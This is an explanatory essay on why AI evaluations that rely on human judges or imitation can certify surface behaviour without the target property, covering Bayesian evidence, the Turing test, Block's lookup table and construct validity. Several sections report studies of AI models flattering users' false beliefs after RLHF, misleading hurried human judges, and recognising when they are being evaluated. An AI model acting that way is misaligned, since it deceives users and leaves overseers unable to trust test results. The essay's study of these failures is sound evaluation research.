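# How evaluations judged by people or by imitation can certify surface behaviour and miss the property they target

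## What a test must show before it certifies a property

An AI evaluation is a way to learn about an AI system by setting it tasks and scoring what it produces. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, customers compare the results, and regulators have begun to rely on them. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) note in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Most of these readers want to know whether the system can do a certain kind of work or is safe to release to the public, and they take the score as the answer.

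Suppose a learner driver passes the written test by memorising the answer key. The result gives the examiner no reason to think that the learner can drive, or that they can't, since plenty of good drivers pass the same test. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) use this example in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* to explain a weakness of robot benchmarks. It applies just as well to tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

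The *target property* is the ability, disposition or trait that the examiner wants to establish, here the ability to drive. The *surface behaviour* is the output that the examiner sees and scores, here a column of ticks. The *judge* is the person, program or model that decides whether the output passes, and a language model that does this is an *LLM judge*. An *imitator* is a system that produces passing output on the test without having the target property. An imitator need not intend to deceive, since the memorising learner may sincerely believe that this is what studying means. Whether a system is an imitator also depends on the target property, so the same learner would not be one on a test of memory.

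An evaluation can rest on imitation in two ways. In one, a judge accepts the output, as when a reader finds an argument sound or a user presses the thumbs-up button. In the other, someone compares the output with what a person would produce. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in typed conversation, does this with a live judge, and automated versions use a formula. ROUGE scores a summary by how much of its wording overlaps with a human-written summary. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an early summarising model that learned to score well on ROUGE with summaries that people could barely read.

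Some targets cannot be faked. If the target is to produce valid proofs, a system meets it when a proof-checking program accepts its proof. Salaudeen and colleagues use *criterion* for a target that can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a given algebra textbook, and *construct* for an abstract one, such as mathematical reasoning. Imitation becomes a problem when the target is a construct, and most of the properties people worry about in AI are constructs.

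### The arithmetic of a pass

How much should a pass change an observer's mind? Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the answer in one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | property) / P(pass | no property)

The prior odds are the observer's odds, before the test, that the system has the property, and the posterior odds are the observer's odds after it passes. P(pass | property) is the probability that a system with the property passes, and P(pass | no property) is the probability that a system without it passes. The first probability divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*, which fully measures the evidence that a pass provides.

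If systems with the property pass a test 95% of the time and imitators pass it 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A pass then moves an undecided observer from 50% to about 51% confidence that the system has the property. If imitators pass only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9.5, and a pass moves the same observer to about 90%. Systems with the property score 95% on both tests, so nobody could tell the tests apart from those scores alone.

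Making a test harder does not by itself make it better evidence. If 38% of the systems with the property pass and 36% of the imitators do, the ratio is the same as with the weak test's 95% and 90%. A failure on the weak test is more informative than a pass, because it lowers an undecided observer's confidence from 50% to 33%. Forty-two independent passes on the weak test would together match one pass on the strong test, but repeated passes are often not independent. A learner who has memorised the answer key, for example, will pass every time. The observer's prior also matters, since one who starts at 10% reaches only 51% after a pass on the strong test.

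Jiang and colleagues set a stricter standard, counting a score as evidence of a capability only if every system that reaches it has the capability. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) similarly rejects any benchmark that a system without the target mechanism can satisfy. Read literally, these standards require P(pass | no property) to be zero. Few tests meet that requirement, and a test that one imitator in ten passes is still worth running. The strict rule works better as a prompt for evaluators to look for an imitator that passes and see how hard it is to find one.

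Jiang and colleagues tested whether a robot control program could score well on LIBERO without reading the instructions. LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks for robot arms, each with a written instruction, and 79 papers reported results on it in March 2026 alone. The team built a deliberately small program that had no component for reading language and looked up each task by its index number. On LIBERO's four parts it succeeded 99.0%, 100%, 98.8% and 92.4% of the time, against best published results of 99.8%, 100%, 99.5% and 98.8%. A high score on LIBERO is therefore poor evidence that a robot understands instructions. On RoboCasa, a benchmark of kitchen tasks, the same program scored 18.8% against a best result of 79.2%. The experiment does not establish how many of the published systems resemble this program.

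Psychologists have long experience of this kind of search. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts a 2007 study in which babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. The babies nearly always reached for the helper, which the researchers took as a preference for kindness. A second team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene, so a baby who merely enjoyed bouncing would also have passed the test. When the climber bounced in both scenes, the preference vanished. The original study's first author disputed the new design. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

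A system can have the property and still fail the test, which lowers the numerator, P(pass | property). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because the wording of the question confused her. A model may likewise fail because of the prompt's format. Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, the underlying capacity, from *performance*, its expression on one occasion. When competent systems often fail a test, a pass is weaker evidence of the property, unless imitators fail even more often.

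### Why training raises the imitator's pass rate

For language models the denominator is often high because of how developers make them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article or a forum thread, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the result to an author who can write many characters, because continuing a forum argument well takes some modelling of the people arguing. Pretraining therefore produces a model that sounds like a person by default. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has written that it would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like.

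Human text also records what other humans find convincing. An essay in YFile (2023) makes this point about LaMDA, a Google language model whose talk of its own feelings persuaded one of the company's engineers. The training text contained a lot of information about which descriptions of feelings people believe, so a believable description from the model was much weaker evidence that it had feelings. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* calls this the gaming problem, meaning that a system may show the markers of a property because it has the property or because it has learned how to persuade us.

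Training a model to predict text can also give it the property itself. Marks and colleagues give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue reliably only if it has learned how to multiply. There are too many products to memorise, so a model that imitates without this ability soon fails on new numbers. A model expressing sympathy, however, may satisfy the judge every time with a well-chosen stock phrase. Pretraining therefore raises both terms of the likelihood ratio, by amounts that depend on the property.

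The second stage, post-training, turns the predictor into an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers usually first fine-tune the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. When the ratings come from people, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and that network then does the rating. Developers also use ratings from other models and automatic checks such as software tests. They still use human preferences too, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection among the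 jobs of its crowd workers.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of this stage. In this model, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β measures how hard the developer optimises, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Any trait over-represented among highly rated responses becomes more common, whether or not the developer wants it. If the model almost always answered one way before this stage, little changes, because there is hardly anything else to reweight.

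The three researchers also ran public reward models on factual questions in which the user had voiced a false belief. For each question they compared 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing answers earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The team then drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of draws grew, agreement with the false belief rose on those questions and fell on the others. The second stage reliably pushes a model towards whatever the rater rewards, which was the truth on most of these questions and flattery on the rest. When the judge in an evaluation has much the same tastes as the rater in training, the model has in effect been trained to please that judge, and an imitator is more likely to pass.

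Examinations designed for people can mislead when given to models, partly because examiners chose the questions with human confusions in mind. A student who does not understand the topic will usually get at least one of them wrong. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such a test is valid for a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do. A test's likelihood ratio depends on who takes it, so a ratio that holds for people may not hold for models.

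### Three different errors

When a pass misleads, one of three things has usually gone wrong, and each calls for a different repair.

Human judges may be fooled. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. People approved 46.7% of wrong answers before the model went through RLHF with a general reward model and 70.2% afterwards. The experiment is weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does, though. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that some 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model never saw the passage. When they repaired this setting, using a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the effect disappeared. They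 did not repeat the human judging or re-run the other two settings, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The figure from before RLHF is safer to use, and even then hurried readers approved nearly half of the wrong answers.

The second error is to measure the wrong outcome, which can happen even when the judges are accurate. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after a small group of users appeared to like it in a trial. They may well have liked it, but the update also made the model markedly sycophantic, to the point of validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it followed the users' verdict although some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. More users, or more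 attentive ones, would not have helped, because people can enjoy a conversation that does not serve them well.

A result may also be correct for the test but not hold outside it. CALVIN, another robot benchmark, scores a system by how many tasks it completes in a chain of five. Its official test always places the blocks in the same positions. When Jiang and colleagues moved the blocks to other positions within the range used in training, one leading system's average dropped from 4.17 tasks to 3.14. Another worry with language models is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the internal states of Claude Sonnet 5 appeared largely to distinguish evaluations from real use, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

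### Three views of the inference

People disagree about what passing a test can establish. On the *behavioural view*, passing a demanding enough test is sufficient evidence of the property, or is all that having the property means. On the *internal view*, the property depends on how the behaviour is produced, so behavioural tests alone cannot show whether it is present. On the *measurement view*, each interpretation of a score is a separate claim that needs its own evidence, including evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure.

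Views divide most sharply over the perfect imitator, a system that passes every outward test anyone could devise. *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that anyone who denies consciousness to such a system, while granting it to humans on the same evidence, must either appeal to something nobody can observe or doubt every mind except their own. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) argues instead that genuine intelligence requires human-like cognitive processes and that matching output may be only sophisticated mimicry. On the first view, demanding enough tests should drive P(pass | no property) towards zero, while on the second it can stay high for some properties whatever the test.

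On the measurement view, that probability has to be found case by case, and larger claims need more evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a system that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its performance is reasonable support for the claim that it can solve textbook algebra questions, but much weaker support for the claim that it reasons like a human expert. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that educational and psychological testing developed its theory of validity to infer hidden traits from scores, which is what people now want to do with language models. Researchers disagree about whether the human names for those traits fit machines. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where researchers walked to different parts of the room to show how far they agreed with provocative statements about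 AI. They had almost no consensus on what "reasoning" in an AI system is, or whether it exists.

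## Can behaviour alone establish a property?

Alan Turing had a way to avoid disputes about what words like "reasoning" mean. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing wrote that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use "machine" and "think", it would have to be found by an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with one that people could answer by running a trial.

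### Turing's game

Turing first describes the imitation game with three human players. A man and a woman, both out of sight, type answers to an interrogator who must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before. Later writers usually have the judge tell a machine from a person, and Turing came close to this himself. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes a 1952 BBC discussion in which Turing proposed a jury that would sometimes question a real man, so that its members could not answer "machine" every time without thinking.

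Typing hides the voice and the body, and the questions can cover almost any subject. Turing's examples include a chess problem, a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. His sample answer to the sum, given after a 30-second pause, is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Later in the paper he explains that a machine would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away. He accepts that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it played badly, so he treats a pass as sufficient for thinking but not necessary.

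Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon, said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that by this standard the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. Two people could each believe that they think and the other does not, but rather than argue about it endlessly, we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Anyone who assumes that strangers think because of how they converse needs a reason not to assume the same of a machine that converses equally well.

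Turing's argument shows that nobody can fairly demand certainty that a machine thinks, but it does not show that equal behaviour deserves equal confidence. We know more about strangers than their conversation. They have brains like ours and learned to talk much as we did, so we start out nearly certain that they think. We start with lower prior odds that a machine thinks, so if it converses as well as a stranger, we still end with lower posterior odds.

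Turing also pointed out that examiners already use a version of his game when they hold a viva voce (an oral examination) to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his invented example, the examiner asks the writer of "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. The witness says it wouldn't scan. The examiner replies that "a winter's day" would scan, and the witness answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. A machine that only plays a recording of a sonnet could not answer such questions. The behavioural view is most persuasive when the examiner is free to follow up like this, which would also soon expose the learner driver who memorised the answer key.

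A comparison from Shieber explains why the view attracts some people and repels others. Victoria says that her friend Peter is faking a cold to stay off school. This makes sense, because a cold has a hidden cause and Peter can cough without it. Then she says that Pietro, who has just chatted for an hour in perfect Italian, is faking his fluency to win a scholarship. This claim is incoherent, since speaking Italian like that is what fluency is. Much of the dispute about AI is about whether a given property is more like having a cold or more like being fluent in Italian.

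### When critics change the standard

In experiments in 2025 and 2026, judges mistook language models for people, and the Turing test's reputation has suffered. Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reports that experts who met to mark the test's 75th anniversary called it a poor measure of today's systems. They may be right, but a critic who rejects each test as soon as a machine passes it no longer learns anything from the results.

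*The Mimicry Trap*, by Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, gives this habit its name and describes it in three parts. An observer is committed in advance to the belief that a certain kind of being cannot have a capacity. The being then does something that would count as evidence of the capacity in anyone else. The observer keeps the belief by relabelling the evidence as imitation, instinct or memorised material. Each step can be reasonable on its own, but the observer goes wrong by relabelling so freely that no evidence could ever count.

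Gilestro's main historical case is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston whose poems printers refused to publish in 1772 because they did not believe she had written them. Eighteen prominent Bostonians gave her what amounted to an oral exam, and she satisfied them. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". He did not say what a poem by her would have to contain to change his mind. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the argument, and that the wrongs done to enslaved people have no parallel in debates about software. His other cases are animals, including bumblebees that learned to roll a ball to a target by watching another bee. When tested alone, they rolled the nearest ball rather than the one they had seen move, which is hard to describe as copying.

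Setting a new standard is sometimes legitimate, as Gilestro accepts. The second team in the puppet study was right to change the test after the babies had passed it, because the team had found another way to pass. The team could also say what result would show it was wrong. A critic has good reason to ask for another test if they can identify a particular imitator and a test that would detect it.

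### Block's table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block tried to produce an imitator that no test could catch. He first strengthened his opponents' position. Human judges are gullible. A simple program called ELIZA, which played a psychiatrist by turning people's statements back into questions, so impressed its inventor's secretary that she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block therefore took the judge out of the definition and granted that we can say what makes a reply sensible. Because an intelligent being might be paralysed or unwilling to talk, he required only the capacity to reply. On the resulting definition, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.

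Philosophers had long objected to behavioural definitions of pain by imagining a perfect actor who shows every sign of pain and feels none. Block also conceded that this objection did not carry over to intelligence, because it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. A counterexample to a behavioural definition of intelligence would therefore have to be something other than an actor.

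Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only so many characters in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A large, well-funded team could in principle record every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by deciding each time what a particular person would say (Block uses his Aunt Bertha). When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. When the judge responds, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

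The tape holds a sensible reply to anything the judge types, so the machine has the capacity the definition requires. Yet Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how behaviour comes about, so two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one is intelligent.

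Block's argument excludes only systems whose inner workings are as simple as the table's. He did not require machines to work as we do. He imagined Martians whose minds work quite differently from ours and who write for our journals and enjoy our films, and he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He wanted intelligence to involve a certain "richness" of processing, and he admitted that he could not say what that was. He did not think he needed to, because we can reject a definition of life that implies paper clips are alive even if we don't have a better one.

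### The size of the table, and Shieber's reply

The table is possible only in principle, because it would need far too many entries to build. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of conversations the table must cover. At that rate, there are about 2^500, or 10^150, possible conversations of 500 characters (about 100 words). The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so a table with one entry per atom would cover one in 10^70 of these conversations. Block also described a version that stores a single reply to each possible remark, so the number of entries grows only with the judge's characters. This version allows somewhat longer conversations before it also needs more entries than there are atoms.

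Block knew about this problem, and roughly estimated 10^1500 conversations for an hour's talk. He answered that behaviourists were making a claim about what intelligence is, and that a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He also suggested that a machine that only had to do as well as a typical person might manage with a much smaller table and some of ELIZA's tricks, because real people get bored, misread questions and ramble.

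Shieber concedes the logical point but asks how much it should matter to someone judging a real machine. He borrows the idea of an *interactive proof* from computer science, where a verifier gives a prover random challenges and accepts a small, calculable risk of error. Suppose Peter says that two large networks of dots and lines have different structures, and Victoria cannot check this herself. She secretly picks one network at random, shuffles its dots and asks him which one it was. He can work it out if the structures differ, but if they are the same he can only guess. His chance of guessing correctly k times in a row is 1/2^k, which is below one in a million for 20 rounds.

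Shieber treats a conversation as a proof of this sort. He credits a machine with a general ability if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of questions, including those that nobody will ever ask. If a judge draws k sequences at random, the probability that a machine without this ability would respond sensibly to more than three-quarters of them is less than e^(−k/16). That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. Success on a random sample is therefore evidence that the machine would also handle most of the sequences it was not asked.

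This matters for the table because its makers cannot know which questions the judge will ask. A table with answers to only those questions could be quite small, but the makers must store answers to at least half of all the questions it could be asked, and the space needed grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber estimated the space available by allowing one bit for every region of the smallest size that could plausibly hold one, throughout the part of the universe that could affect the machine, and rounding the total up to 10^200 bits. A table of that size could cover only about 670 characters of conversation, or less than a minute of speech. If the estimate were too low by 1,000 orders of magnitude, the limit would still be around 4,000 characters, or under five minutes.

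*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) lowered the limit on how long a test a lookup table could pass to about 27 seconds, by also ruling out memory too distant to return an answer in time. For a table with a radius of one mile that stores a terabit in each cubic centimetre, the limit was under six seconds.

Block's table therefore does not increase P(pass | no property) for any real system in an open conversation of more than a minute. It still refutes the claim that intelligence *means* the capacity to reply sensibly, but someone deciding whether to trust a particular model can ignore it if the judge chooses the questions freely. Shieber warns about the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics that the machine handles well, so the transcript impresses people who were not there. He also gives a six-line program that can pass two Turing tests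 at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. His proof depends on the judge's free choice of questions, but most AI benchmarks put a fixed list of questions to every system, so a system can pass by memorising the answers to that list.

### What a trained model changes

A language model cannot be a lookup table of all its training text. Gilestro compares Llama 3.1 70B, which takes up about 140 gigabytes, with its training text, which he puts at 4 to 15 terabytes. The model is 30 to 100 times smaller, so it must have compressed what it learned. He notes that a model can still memorise particular passages and test questions, and that compression does not amount to understanding, since ordinary programs compress files without understanding them.

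A system that isn't a lookup table can still rely on shortcuts instead of understanding. *Representation in large language models* (2025) cites 2019 work on how BERT, an early language model, judged whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied partly on a rule of thumb that a sentence follows from any other that contains all its words. By that rule, "the dog bit the man" implies "the man bit the dog". The rule takes up almost no space and applies to sentences the model has never seen, so neither its size nor new examples of the usual kind would reveal it. To detect it, an examiner has to think of testing sentences that share the same words but don't follow from each other, such as these two.

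Shieber's calculation assumes that the judge draws at random from all possible conversations, which no human judge does. People mostly ask common questions, and the human text used to train a model contains many of them. The statistics therefore support a conclusion about common questions but provide little evidence about unusual ones. As Shieber points out, a judge who notices a weak answer and asks follow-up questions about it can do better than random choice, which is another reason to prefer an oral examination to a questionnaire.

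If the judge is excellent and the model passes, Shieber's proof shows that the model has a general ability to respond sensibly. For a trained model, this could be a general ability to produce what a person would have said. Block had considered a similar machine, a computer that held a full description of a person's psychology and worked out from it what that person would type. Such a machine doesn't need an enormous table, and if it can run for an hour, it can probably run for a decade. Block thought that it arguably had no thoughts of its own. Shieber found this view hard to distinguish from the claim that no symbol-processing machine could think, and reports that Block told him in 2002 that the view went too far.

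Whether the distinction matters depends on the property. If a system works out what a good mathematician would write, and gets it right on problems that nobody has solved before, it is hard to say what mathematical ability it lacks. Here Block's remark about actors favours the behavioural view. But a system that works out what an honest person would say may be able to say something else when that serves it better. An actor can portray pain, honesty and concern for others without having them. Researchers face the same difficulty when they try to distinguish moral reasoning from an imitation of its form. Shieber's reply is therefore good support for tests of ability but much weaker support for tests of character. He claims only to have answered Block, and accepts that another argument against the Turing test might succeed.

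### Competence and mechanism

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with two students, one who passes by cheating and one who knows the subject but fails from nerves. It criticises language model researchers for worrying almost entirely about cases like the first. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that comparisons between people and models can also be unfair, because the people often get instructions and practice trials while the model gets neither.

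Researchers disagree about whether models have any such gap between competence and performance. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) reports the linguist Roni Katzir's view that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so its failures are failures of competence. If so, behavioural tests would be more trustworthy for models than for people, who can underperform because of nerves or a bad day. The paper suggests looking for competence in the probabilities a model assigns to different sentences, and for performance in what it writes when prompted. A model may answer a question about grammar incorrectly yet assign the grammatical sentence the higher probability, which makes the simple form of Katzir's view hard to defend. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) leaves open whether the distinction applies to models at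 all.

Probabilities are still outputs, and the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken* that there are hard limits to what we can learn about intelligence from behaviour. He says AI companies make matters worse by chasing high scores, and cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. To show that a system is intelligent, he argues, researchers need to uncover the mechanisms that produce its behaviour.

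Inspecting how a system works can reveal differences that testing its behaviour misses. For example, two programs might agree on every question in an arithmetic test, even though one multiplies and the other looks up the answers in a table. More questions will distinguish them only if the examiner happens to ask about a number missing from the table, but anyone who can read the programs can see where their answers will differ. Trained networks are much harder to read, although in one case researchers recovered the positions of the pieces from inside a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello.

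Knowing a system's mechanism does not tell us whether it reasons, however, unless we also have some account of which mechanisms amount to reasoning. Block's unexplained "richness" was a placeholder for such an account. Many people argue that a language model cannot reason because it only predicts the next word. Gilestro replies that brains, at the lowest level, only pass electrical signals, and nobody concludes that people cannot reason. Evidence about mechanisms also rests partly on behaviour, because researchers identify mechanisms largely by their effects. For example, they call part of a network an adding circuit because the network gets sums wrong when they interfere with that part.

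Gilestro proposes that what we know of a system's construction and workings should set the prior, which its behaviour then updates. He asks sceptics to imagine that a language model had arrived on an alien probe, with the same behaviour and internal workings but no known history. He suspects that many of us would think it more likely to be intelligent. Some of that difference is justified, because a model trained on human text has had ample opportunity to learn what people find convincing. Gilestro accepts that history is evidence, and asks how much weight it can still carry as other evidence builds up.

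### What would count against each view

He also challenges sceptics with what he calls the concession test. Suppose that models keep improving until they match or exceed human experts on unfamiliar problems, and that their internal workings look more sophisticated too. At what point would the sceptic agree that this is no longer mimicry? The sceptic has to commit beforehand to a test that someone could run and that would also count for a human or an animal.

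Some holders of the internal view can meet these terms. Block allowed that if human beings turned out to work like his table, he might have to call the table intelligent. His view therefore depends on the factual claim that human minds don't work that way, which he thought psychology overwhelmingly supported. Someone who shares Millière's outlook could say in advance what mechanism would persuade them. For multiplication, it might be a digit-by-digit procedure that works on numbers the model has never seen and whose removal destroys the model's ability to multiply.

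The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that intelligence requires handling meanings and that language models handle only the form of text, so they have no intelligence however they behave. Gilestro thinks Floridi does not meet the terms, because he never says what observation would show a model handling meanings. Gilestro offers to withdraw the objection if someone describes such an observation.

Someone who holds that passing a test is very good evidence of a property should also give up that view for a given test if a real system passes it but lacks the property by a standard we would apply to people. The small robot program that did well on LIBERO without reading the instructions was such a system. A behaviourist can reply that LIBERO was not demanding enough. That is fair if they say which test would be, but someone who gives this reply after every new imitator is changing the standard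 each time a system meets it, as Gilestro's sceptics do.

The stronger version of the view says that having the property just means passing the test. No system could then pass and lack the property, so no such case could refute the view. This makes it a definition, and the only question is whether to adopt it. Few people would object to defining fluency in Italian this way, but the same kind of definition for honesty would count people as honest if they lied only in situations no test could cover.

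## The measurement view: validity as something to be tested

People who read a test score usually want to know what they can conclude from it about one model, and they can make progress on that without first settling what honesty or reasoning is. For example, researchers tested the robot benchmark LIBERO with a program that could not read, and they didn't need a theory of understanding to do it. On the measurement view, whether a score reflects a property is always an empirical question of this kind.

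To estimate a likelihood ratio, an evaluator also needs some systems that lack the property, to measure how often they pass the test. The robot team could build such a system, but it is much harder to find a model that everyone agrees cannot reason. Neither the behavioural view nor the internal view supplies that pass rate for a given test. Psychologists had the same difficulty with anxiety and intelligence, which nobody can observe directly, and they worked out indirect ways to check their tests.

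### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) begins with a test that is easy to validate. An employer doesn't care whether workers can arrange blocks, but if scores on a block test predict job performance, that is enough to justify using it. A test of anxiety is harder to validate, because no single outcome counts as the true measure of anxiety.

Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that one falls perfectly as the other rises.) That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms. But it doesn't show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might measure ambition instead, and ambitious students might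 sweat too.

The researcher therefore looks for facts that one explanation predicts and the other does not. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They barely correlate with social class or career aims, though they probably would if the test measured ambition. None of these results is decisive, but a test of ambition would be unlikely to produce all of them. Construct validity is a matter of degree and depends on how well the whole pattern of results fits the claim.

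Cronbach and Meehl call the set of predictions around a construct a *nomological network*. It links the construct to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. Nobody can validate a test of "reasoning" in a language model if reasoning has no such links. If it has them and the predictions keep failing, the test's author has to give up the claim that the test measures reasoning.

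One of their checks applies directly to AI. When coaching raises pupils' test scores, the test may well measure intellectual ability if their schoolwork also improves, but it is a poor measure if only the scores rise. Developers coach their models constantly, so when a benchmark score rises, it is worth asking what else improved.

### Agreement, separation and prediction

Convergent validity is agreement between different tests of the same property. For example, models that rank high on one reasoning benchmark should rank high on another. Discriminant validity means that a test does not correlate strongly with properties it is not meant to measure, so a bias benchmark should not simply rank models by reading comprehension. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome, such as whether the models with the best coding scores fix the most bugs at work.

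The first two ideas come from Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They noted that every test measures a trait by some method, and that the method also affects the score. To separate the two influences, they proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. In one early study, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test also measured both traits. The ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with the ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy on the word test. The children's ratings probably reflected a general opinion of each classmate more than courtesy.

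A test can also fail by correlating too strongly with tests of other properties. The parts of a "social intelligence" test from the same period correlated no better with each other than with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness, which left little reason to think that the test measured anything new.

### Larger claims need more evidence

Salaudeen and colleagues turn these ideas into a procedure for AI. Their example is GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer even with Google. The same GPQA score could support three increasingly broad claims.

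The smallest claim someone could make from a GPQA score is that the model accurately answers multiple-choice questions of that kind. GPQA measures this directly, so an evaluator mainly has to check that the questions cover the subjects properly (*content validity*) and that the result holds in other settings (*external validity*). A larger claim is that the model can answer graduate-level science questions in general. This requires evidence of *criterion validity*, such as a correlation with scores on real graduate exams, which the paper that introduced GPQA did not provide. The largest claim is that the model has general reasoning ability. An evaluator would then also have to show that GPQA scores agree with scores on other reasoning tests and reflect more than memorised facts.

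The framework also covers what happens when people act on a score (*consequential validity*). For example, an employer might replace scientists with a model that is good only at multiple-choice questions. Salaudeen and colleagues want stronger evidence when the possible harm is greater, so a claim about reasoning would need independent replication if it concerned medical triage but not if it concerned a puzzle game.

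A score can be useful for prediction even if nobody knows what it measures. If scores on olympiad problems reliably predicted scores on textbook algebra, a school could use them for that purpose without settling what mathematical reasoning is. The framework still requires judgement, however. Salaudeen and colleagues call their own ratings of the GPQA evidence subjective, and two careful evaluators could disagree about whether a claim has enough support.

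### What benchmark papers report

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how often benchmark developers provide such evidence. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search, a language model and then human reviewers narrowed these to 445 articles that introduced a benchmark. A group of 29 experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each article.

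Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned something people define in conflicting ways, such as harmlessness. About six in ten articles therefore had either a contested definition or none. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest could not easily tell whether one model's lead was due to chance. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4%, though in some cases the reviewers accepted a mere suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better.

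The review also describes how a convenient source of questions can narrow what a test measures. Examiners who set a maths paper for students without calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses those questions cannot predict how a model will perform with larger numbers, which language models have handled poorly.

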